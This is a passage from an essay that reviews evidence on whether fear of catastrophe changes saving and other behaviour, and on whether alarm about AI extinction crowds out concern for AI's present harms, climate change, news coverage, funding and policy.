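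A defender could reply that the people who chose 5 or more only indicate a country's mood, and that everyone else there is probably more worried too. This helps, but not enough, because by Slemrod's own 1982 calculation a fall of 4.1 points would require the whole population to raise its estimate of the thirty-year risk by at least 13 percentage points. On his middle assumption about how willing people are to shift their spending, the increase would have to be about 21 points.

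Later events in the United States also count against the estimate. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) reports that the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of world war fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% in 1989. If saving rose 4.1 points for every ten-point fall in that share, the American saving rate should have risen by more than nine points, nearly doubling. Instead, households saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983. Other things changed in those years, but it is hard to believe they hid an effect that large.

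The result also depends on how much weight each country gets. Slemrod gave larger countries more weight, which is reasonable if their figures are more reliable. When he weighted all twenty equally, the estimate fell to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, which is compatible with no effect. Sweden saved as little as the United States, although only 30% of Swedes expected war. But the estimate did not shrink when he left out the United States, so the United States alone can't explain it.

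Slemrod noted that "world war" may mean different things in different languages, and that the results for the other factors in his equation were very different when he used only the twelve countries from an earlier study. With twenty countries and six possible explanations of saving, small choices in the analysis can change the results a great deal. The published version, Slemrod (1990), covers nineteen countries and gives the same 4.1 points. But Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey, whose 1985 work Slemrod cites, had found no consistent relationship between saving and fear of war in several advanced countries.

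### Asking the savers themselves

Russett and Lackey found that, among people in an American election survey who saved at all, those who were more afraid of nuclear war tended to save less. Russett and Slemrod then designed a survey specifically to study this link, which nobody had done before, according to their grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding.

Russett and Slemrod interviewed Americans by telephone in April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be spending their existing savings. Fear of war was also linked to how their saving had changed and to how much they planned to save compared with their current saving. These links remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

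This is better evidence than the comparison of countries because it compares each person's fear with their own savings. It still can't show that one caused the other. People on low incomes find it harder to save and may also feel less safe, and survey questions about income and wealth rarely capture how secure someone's finances are. A generally pessimistic person may expect war and also see little point in planning. Someone who has saved nothing might even use the thought of war as an excuse. A recession also began and Iraq invaded Kuwait between the two rounds of interviews, and both events could have changed people's savings and their fears.

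All three studies also use "fear" loosely. They mostly measure how likely people, or the clock's editors, thought war was. That estimate is the right thing to measure when studying the effect of a shorter time horizon, but we can learn little from it about any further effect of the emotion itself.

Later economists seem to have taken up the idea more often than they have repeated the survey. Most of the works that cite the published version, Russett and Slemrod (1993), concern rare economic disasters, natural disasters, terrorism or share prices. The University of Michigan's *How America Responds (Part 1)*, a survey of Americans after the attacks of September 2001, reports that 32% of people whose sense of personal safety had been badly shaken thought it was a good time to invest in shares, compared with 54% of those who felt little affected. The comparison has the same weakness, since naturally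 anxious people may have been more shaken by the attacks and already warier of shares.

### Five dollars now or $500 after the end

Harold Camping, president of the Christian network Family Radio, announced that on 21 May 2011 God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to five months of horror before the world was destroyed. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards. If he was right, money would be useless to his followers after that date, whether or not God saved them.

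In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) tested whether Camping's followers believed his prediction. On the last two Sundays before the predicted date, they offered followers outside a Bible study he led a choice between $5 that day and a larger sum in four weeks, after the world was supposed to have ended. They made the same offer at a nearby Seventh-day Adventist church, whose members also expect a day of judgement but believe nobody can know the date.

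Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. The researchers tossed one or more coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag. Participants who had circled the amount on the ball received a cheque for it, payable in four weeks, and the others received $5 at once. Nobody could gain by misreporting their preferences, because circling an amount affected only what they received if that amount was drawn.

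The typical Adventist wanted at least $7 to wait. Of the 23 Camping followers, 22 turned down every amount below $500, and the other wanted at least $200.

To turn these answers into beliefs, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that both groups disliked waiting equally. If b is the probability that a person gives to the world ending before the payment, and v is the smallest later sum that she would accept, then:

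5 = δ × (1 − b) × v

Here δ is the value of a dollar in four weeks to someone who is sure she will be able to spend it. The Adventists' $7 gives δ = 5/7, about 0.71. With v at $500, b is 98.6%, and it could be higher, because many followers might have refused even more than $500. The same formula gives the amount that people with other beliefs should accept.

| Chance that the world ends within four weeks | Smallest later payment worth waiting for |
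|---|---|
| 0% | $7.00 |
| 10% | $7.78 |
| 50% | $14 |
| 90% | $70 |
| 98.6% | $500 |

So somebody with a 10% belief in Camping's date would have behaved almost exactly like an Adventist. The gap is even smaller for an AI catastrophe, because Evan Hubinger's 10% covers ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 0.08% in four weeks, which should add roughly half a cent to the $7. Even Nate Soares's estimate would add only about four cents. If the pharmacist chose $8 next month over $5 today, her choice wouldn't show that her fear was insincere. Testing people's sincerity about AI with money would require a much later payment, and then ordinary impatience and interest would affect their choices far more than a 10% belief in catastrophe.

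The experiment is good evidence that the followers were sincere, since they chose in private and gave up real money. It is weaker evidence that they were 98.6% sure. Someone who circled every worthwhile amount could expect about $79 if the draw took place, so a refusal cost about $74 on average. But the draw had only a 50% chance of taking place for some participants and a 6% chance for the others, so the expected cost of refusing was about $37 and less than $5, respectively. A follower who was 80% sure might pay that much to avoid acting against his faith. Augenblick and colleagues found no difference between the two groups, but with so few people they could have missed one, and ethics rules kept them from offering more money.

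They also considered whether the followers simply distrusted a cheque from strangers. The Adventists' ordinary answers make that less likely, though members of a movement that the press was mocking could have been more suspicious. Some people refused to take part because it felt like gambling or working on the Sabbath, so the most devout may be missing from both groups.

Given what they believed, the followers were right to take the $5. Their mistake was the belief itself, which rested on a numerical reading of the Bible that most Christian authorities rejected. In the days after 21 May, some of them barely responded to the evidence against it. On an online message board, followers proposed one new deadline after another, usually within a day of the last. One allowed for Jerusalem time, and the next for daylight saving. They stopped when Camping declared that a spiritual judgement had taken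 place after all.

### Different beliefs about the end

Camping's followers expected God to end the world very soon and hoped this would be good for them. Other people differ on each of these points. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then gave it to 1,409 American adults. It measures people's beliefs about how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much personal influence they have over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

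Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9% of Billet and colleagues' participants expected the world to end in their lifetime. The participants were chosen from six groups, including Muslims, Jews and people with no religion, so the sample isn't nationally representative, but the figure is close to those from national polls.

They then randomly assigned each person to answer questions about one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The technological risks included AI. People rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as spending 10% of national income, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

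Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme action. These patterns remained when Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and belief in conspiracies.

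People who thought the end of the world would be a good thing were more tolerant of the risks, but the researchers were puzzled to find that they also gave more support to extreme action against those risks. Billet told the German broadcaster DW that believing they have a role in the end, and that a utopia will follow, may help people bear threats that distress others. That might explain their tolerance, but not their support for martial law to prevent something they welcome.

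According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. That is a fairly strong relationship for a survey of attitudes, though most of the differences were due to other factors.

Part of the link between expecting the end of the world and seeing global risks as severe is almost true by definition. Someone who thinks people will soon destroy the world will naturally rate nuclear war as a severe risk, so we learn little from finding the two beliefs together. It would be more surprising if expecting the Rapture made someone worry more about supply chains. Only about 280 people answered about each kind of risk, and AI was just one of the technological risks, so the study is better evidence about global risks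 in general than about AI.

The survey also measured opinions, which people can hold without acting on them. *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, UBC's own account of the survey, includes the claim that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to have children. That may be true, but the survey asked about severity, tolerance and policy, not about children or pensions.

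### "Most people do nothing"

In the 1980s psychologists were puzzled by how little people did about nuclear war. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and summed up the typical response: "Most people do nothing." People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most said they seldom worried about nuclear war. They supported a freeze on nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union froze its own, but they didn't sign petitions, write to politicians or give money to campaigns.

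Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who has a one in three chance of dying from it, doesn't think she can change the odds, and carries on with her life. Some people call her brave, and others say she is in denial.

The minority who did act differed from the rest mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing that action could make a difference. Peace activists thought citizens could prevent a war but nobody could survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought they could survive a war but citizens could not prevent one, and they reported little worry.

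The television film *The Day After* drew a whole country's attention to nuclear war at once. The studies that Fiske reviews found that it made people picture the aftermath as bleaker and, for a few weeks at most, think about nuclear war more often. Some rang anti-nuclear groups for information. But a dozen or so studies found no change in the policies people wanted, and Congress didn't receive a flood of letters. Campaigners have nevertheless cited the film as one that affected public opinion. It may still have influenced particular politicians, which surveys of viewers wouldn't measure.

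Fiske's review is compatible with Slemrod's work, though the two seem to conflict. She looked at political action and preparations for survival, which take effort, whereas saving less takes none. In the simple saving model, a person who puts the chance of dying in a nuclear war before retirement at one in three should save about a fifth less than otherwise. That person could do so without becoming politically active or feeling much fear. One survey that Fiske cites also identified a group of "hedonists", who thought nuclear war likely and concluded that they should enjoy themselves now. They reported only moderate worry, so their estimate of the risk, more than any strong fear, probably made the present seem more important.

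Inaction is therefore a poor test of whether people believe in a danger. The quarter of voters who thought AI would probably end humanity, but named other issues as more important, resemble Fiske's typical American. They may doubt the danger or doubt that anything they do would affect it.

### A shorter horizon or spillover?

A shorter time horizon can justify saving less for the distant future, but spillover from fear would usually have the opposite effect. If general fear makes people slightly more cautious, as experiments suggest, a frightened person should want a larger emergency reserve and fewer risky investments. Researchers can use this difference to tell the two effects apart.

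| Decision | If people are responding to a shorter horizon | If fear is spilling over |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for retirement | Less | The same or more |
| Cash for repairs and illness this year | About the same | More |
| A gamble that pays out tomorrow | About the same | Less willing |
| Estimates of unrelated risks | The same | Higher |

The lower saving that Slemrod and Russett found and the choices of Camping's followers both fit the middle column. If people's beliefs caused this behaviour, it is mostly what we would expect from people acting sensibly on those beliefs, however poor the beliefs were. The wariness about shares after September 2001 could fit either column. Terrorism can hurt company profits, so avoiding shares could be sensible, but it would be spillover if people did so only because they felt less safe on the streets. In Billet's study, the clearest sign of spillover would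 be if people who fear one particular kind of ending rated unconnected risks as more severe, though general pessimism could also explain that.

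## Does fear of an AI catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do harm even if nobody changes their savings or plans in response, because the alarm uses up worry, attention and money that other problems need. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", such as biased decisions and misinformation. Britain's House of Lords likewise said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Some critics add that the distraction suits AI companies, since a debate about future machines puts less pressure on the products they sell now.

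Fear of an AI catastrophe could crowd out people's worry about other problems, the attention they give those problems, or government action on them. A person can worry about biased hiring software as much as ever but stop reading about it, and a government can pass a law against it while hardly anyone is paying attention. Evidence about one of these effects may therefore be of little use in judging the others.

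### The finite pool of worry

In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010), the psychologist Elke Weber describes people as having a finite pool of worry, so that worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. She meant this partly as a warning to climate campaigners that frightening people about the climate might make them care less about something else.

Weber's main experimental evidence comes from Argentine farmers. They planned a growing season twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather, and rated their worries from 0 to 10 each time. The forecast made them worry more about the climate but less about Argentine politics, although the political risk was the same in both scenarios. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of about −0.5). She also cites Pew polls in which the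 share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009, after the financial crisis. The polls are weaker evidence, because Americans were also dividing along party lines over the climate in those years.

Agar and Vilaça think films make superintelligent AI a charismatic threat, and they use Weber's idea of a limited pool of worry to explain why that matters. If the pool can't grow, more worry about AI means less worry about other threats, and they expect duller ones to lose out, above all climate change. They think something similar happens within AI, where talk of the *Terminator* films crowds out concern about lost jobs and the environmental harm from training models. They also describe a collective pool, made up of the worries of all 8.1 billion people. Someone looking for a better cancer treatment can leave the climate to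 others, but only if enough others are worried about it.

Their argument holds only if the pool of worry is full as well as finite, and if people make room for AI by worrying less about the climate. A man who starts worrying about AI might instead worry less about his football team, which would leave his concern for the climate unchanged. The sentence they quote from Weber in support describes attention, not worry, as "small and very finite". Attention is clearly limited, because nobody can read two articles at once, but it is less obvious that a woman who is worried about her mother's health must therefore worry less about her son's.

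Experiments on spillover suggest that if unhappy news makes people gloomier about unrelated dangers, fear of AI should increase other worries rather than crowd them out, at least for a while.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim most directly, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

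Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about its present dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The fourth read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone or politics would not affect the results.

Participants then rated various harms and benefits of AI. In the first experiment, they were asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each one. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines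 changed the ratings. The last column gives the p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
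| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests and a 5% threshold, three or four results would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

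Participants evidently absorbed the headlines, since reading them made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If worry about extinction displaced worry about present harms, the other ratings should have fallen, but most rose slightly. In the first experiment, the rise for immediate harms was almost two thirds as large as the rise for existential ones. These results look more like worry spreading from one risk to another than like a limited amount of worry being divided between them.

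The one fall was in how much people thought present harms would matter, which is close to what the critics are worried about. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose slightly. The average of the two results, weighted by sample size, is a fall of about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. The headlines may therefore have made present harms seem slightly less important, but the data don't support a large effect.

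People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as much greater concern about immediate harms, and the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, repeats that description. But people rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact, so the difference in "concern" is mostly a difference in perceived likelihood. AI already produces misinformation, so someone can be alarmed about extinction and still think misinformation is more likely.

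### What the headlines could not test

Participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same session. A person who sees such headlines every day for a year might react differently, because the worry builds up or because she stops noticing them. Ratings on separate scales can also fail to show a change in priorities. Someone can give 9 out of 10 to both bias and extinction but have time to write to her representative about only one of them.

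The experiments also concern harms from the same technology. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that it would be a little odd if learning of a new way AI could be dangerous made people less worried about the old ones. Climate change is a harder test, because an alarming story about AI gives readers no reason to worry more about the climate.

A commenter on that post adds that worry about present harms could still reduce worry about extinction, even if the reverse doesn't happen. Hoes and Gilardi's data could help test this, because one of their groups read only about present harms.

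The experiments measured what individuals think, but critics are often more worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, makes this distinction by contrasting Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. The review concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim that fear of catastrophe distracts individuals from other concerns, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

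### What COVID-19 did to worry about the climate

If any new threat could crowd out worry about climate change, COVID-19 should have. It arrived suddenly, frightened people all over the world and had little to do with the climate.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as just as serious as before. Their average rating of its seriousness for themselves and their families fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. If anything, they had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

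One weakness is that the finite pool is a theory about worry, and people can judge a problem serious without worrying about it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) asked about worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As COVID-19 took up more of people's worry and attention, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. This is some of the best evidence against the finite pool of worry, and Elke Weber, the psychologist who popularised the idea, helped produce it.

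Not every study supports the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites earlier studies in which climate concern fell slightly in Norway during the pandemic but rose in several other European countries. It also reports a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from the autumn of 2023, in which 56% of people who said the war had completely changed their lives were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whose lives the war had affected least. This is the opposite of what we would expect if worry were finite, although naturally anxious people may have given high answers to both questions. The destruction may also have given the worst affected people more to fear from bad weather. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, by contrast, cites evidence that armed conflicts reduce worry about the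 climate, and calls the evidence for the finite pool mixed.

The evidence about attention is much clearer. Evensen and colleagues analysed about 124 million UK tweets and found that the share containing "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the months after it began, a drop of 56%. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that US Facebook users shared 80% less climate content as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

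The fall on Twitter is surprisingly large. Tweets containing "covid" were only about 1.5% of the total, so if they had displaced all other subjects evenly, each would have lost about 1.5% of its share. Climate change lost more than half. Perhaps grave public problems compete mainly with one another, for the small part of the day people give to them. If so, fear of AI extinction could take attention from climate change even if most people spend most of their time on other things. But lockdowns also stopped the marches and school strikes that had given people something to tweet about, and fear of AI wouldn't stop them.

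### When attention affects support for policies

Competing crises may reduce support for policies as well as attention to a problem. Genschel, Limberg and Seelkopf (2024), in *The climate crisis, policy distraction and support for fuel taxation*, tested this with more than 21,000 people in 17 European countries in April 2022. Mentioning the climate crisis before asking about fuel taxes raised support for them by almost 12 percentage points. Stressing that the worst effects lay far in the future reduced this gain only slightly. Also mentioning COVID-19 or Russia's war in Ukraine removed nearly all of the gain.

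This is the best evidence in the critics' favour. Reminding people of another crisis can make them less willing to pay to solve a problem, even when they remain just as worried about it. But other researchers have found no such effect. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite an experiment in which the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

The result may not carry over to AI either. A fuel tax does nothing about a virus, so a voter who thinks of both has to choose. But a law that makes AI companies test their models and report failures could help against both bias and catastrophe, so a voter alarmed about extinction might support it more strongly. Voters would have to choose between the two kinds of danger only when a measure helps with just one of them, such as compensation for workers who lose their jobs.

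Weber describes a "single action bias" that could also lead one concern to push out others. People who are worried about a risk often take one step to reduce it and then stop, even when further steps would help, apparently because the first step relieves the worry. Somebody who signs a petition against superintelligence might then feel she has dealt with AI and do nothing about the biased software her employer uses, though none of these studies tested this.

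### What the news covered

Alarm in the news rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that the share of AI articles that used some language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Vague references to "AI risks" also became more common, and readers could take them to mean extinction, fraud or almost anything else.

General alarm about AI can grow without stories about extinction replacing stories about present harms. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about long-term risks increased only modestly after ChatGPT's release, while articles about short-term risks increased much more. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news in 27 countries between January 2022 and October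 2024. Harms to society were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related harms, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental harm.

Agar and Vilaça are therefore right that journalists neglected AI's environmental harms, but attention to extinction can hardly be the main reason, since extinction got less coverage than four other kinds of risk. Still, we can't tell from these rankings what journalists would have written if nobody had mentioned extinction. Allaham and colleagues also left out most of the articles they found, often because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge their readers may have had different priorities.

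All of this coverage dates from before 2025. Extinction was then a fairly small part of the news about AI, so it couldn't have crowded out much else. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 brought the subject far more attention, so coverage from that month would be a better test. Researchers could count stories about biased or fraudulent uses of AI in the weeks before and after his post.

### Grants and laws

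Money and legislative time are limited, though worry may not be. If talk of extinction had diverted them from AI's present harms, organisations working on those harms should have begun to struggle after the public statement on extinction in 2023, but that year's grants suggest they did not. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI.

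Foundations may have planned some of these grants before the alarm about extinction began. Interest in AI generally was also growing fast, so groups that work on bias might have received more if extinction had stayed out of the news. The grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but not against a smaller loss.

Policies from 2023 give mixed evidence on this question. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Two days later, the British government opened an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers and only one concerned threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. That division of work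 is reasonable if those bodies and governments do deal with them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. It examines, among other things, whether talk of extinction has caused politicians to focus on the future and whether such a focus would detract from efforts to address present harms. It finds little support for the argument and notes that attention to present harms has in some cases grown alongside talk of extinction.

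At least one prominent critic, Arvind Narayanan, has said publicly that he was wrong to think concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms. He thinks the evidence does not show that it has distracted either individuals or the coalitions that lobby for laws. In his view, campaigners against present harms and campaigners against extinction have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are mostly unwilling to cooperate. His opinion carries some weight because he still rejects much of what campaigners against extinction believe, and thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

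In a more recent study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal laws, proposals and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents most often covered the security and reliability of AI systems and failures of governance. They less often covered environmental harm and most social and economic risks, such as AI making human work seem less valuable.

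This is not clear evidence of crowding out, because the documents also barely covered what happens when many AI systems interact, a danger that people worried about catastrophe take seriously. General laws on employment and discrimination, which the study leaves out, already cover some of the social harms, and Hung and colleagues warn that little coverage does not prove weak regulation. They also treat the six years as a single period, so their figures can't show whether present harms received a smaller share of the coverage after 2023.

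### Which resources the claim fits

| Resource | Does alarm about AI extinction crowd out other concerns? |
|---|---|
| Worry about AI's present harms | Probably not, at least soon after people read a few headlines |
| Worry about climate change | Largely untested for AI; studies of COVID-19 mostly suggest not |
| Public attention | Plausible, since COVID-19 sharply reduced attention to the climate, but untested for AI |
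| News about AI's present harms | No sign of it up to 2024; untested for the much greater alarm of 2026 |
| Support for particular policies | One large experiment found this with other crises; untested for AI |
| Grants and laws | No sign of a large loss in 2023; smaller losses remain possible |

Fear of AI is therefore unlikely to make the pharmacist care less about the climate. But she may well read less about the climate if she spends her evenings reading stories about Hubinger and Coxon.

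We can know without an experiment that one concern crowds out another only when they share a fixed budget. If a foundation has $10 million for work on AI this year, any dollar it spends on preventing extinction can't go to work on biased software. Whether that is a mistake depends on how large the two dangers are and how much good the money would do against each. Two people who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and 10% may disagree about how to spend the money, even if they agree about how worry and attention work.
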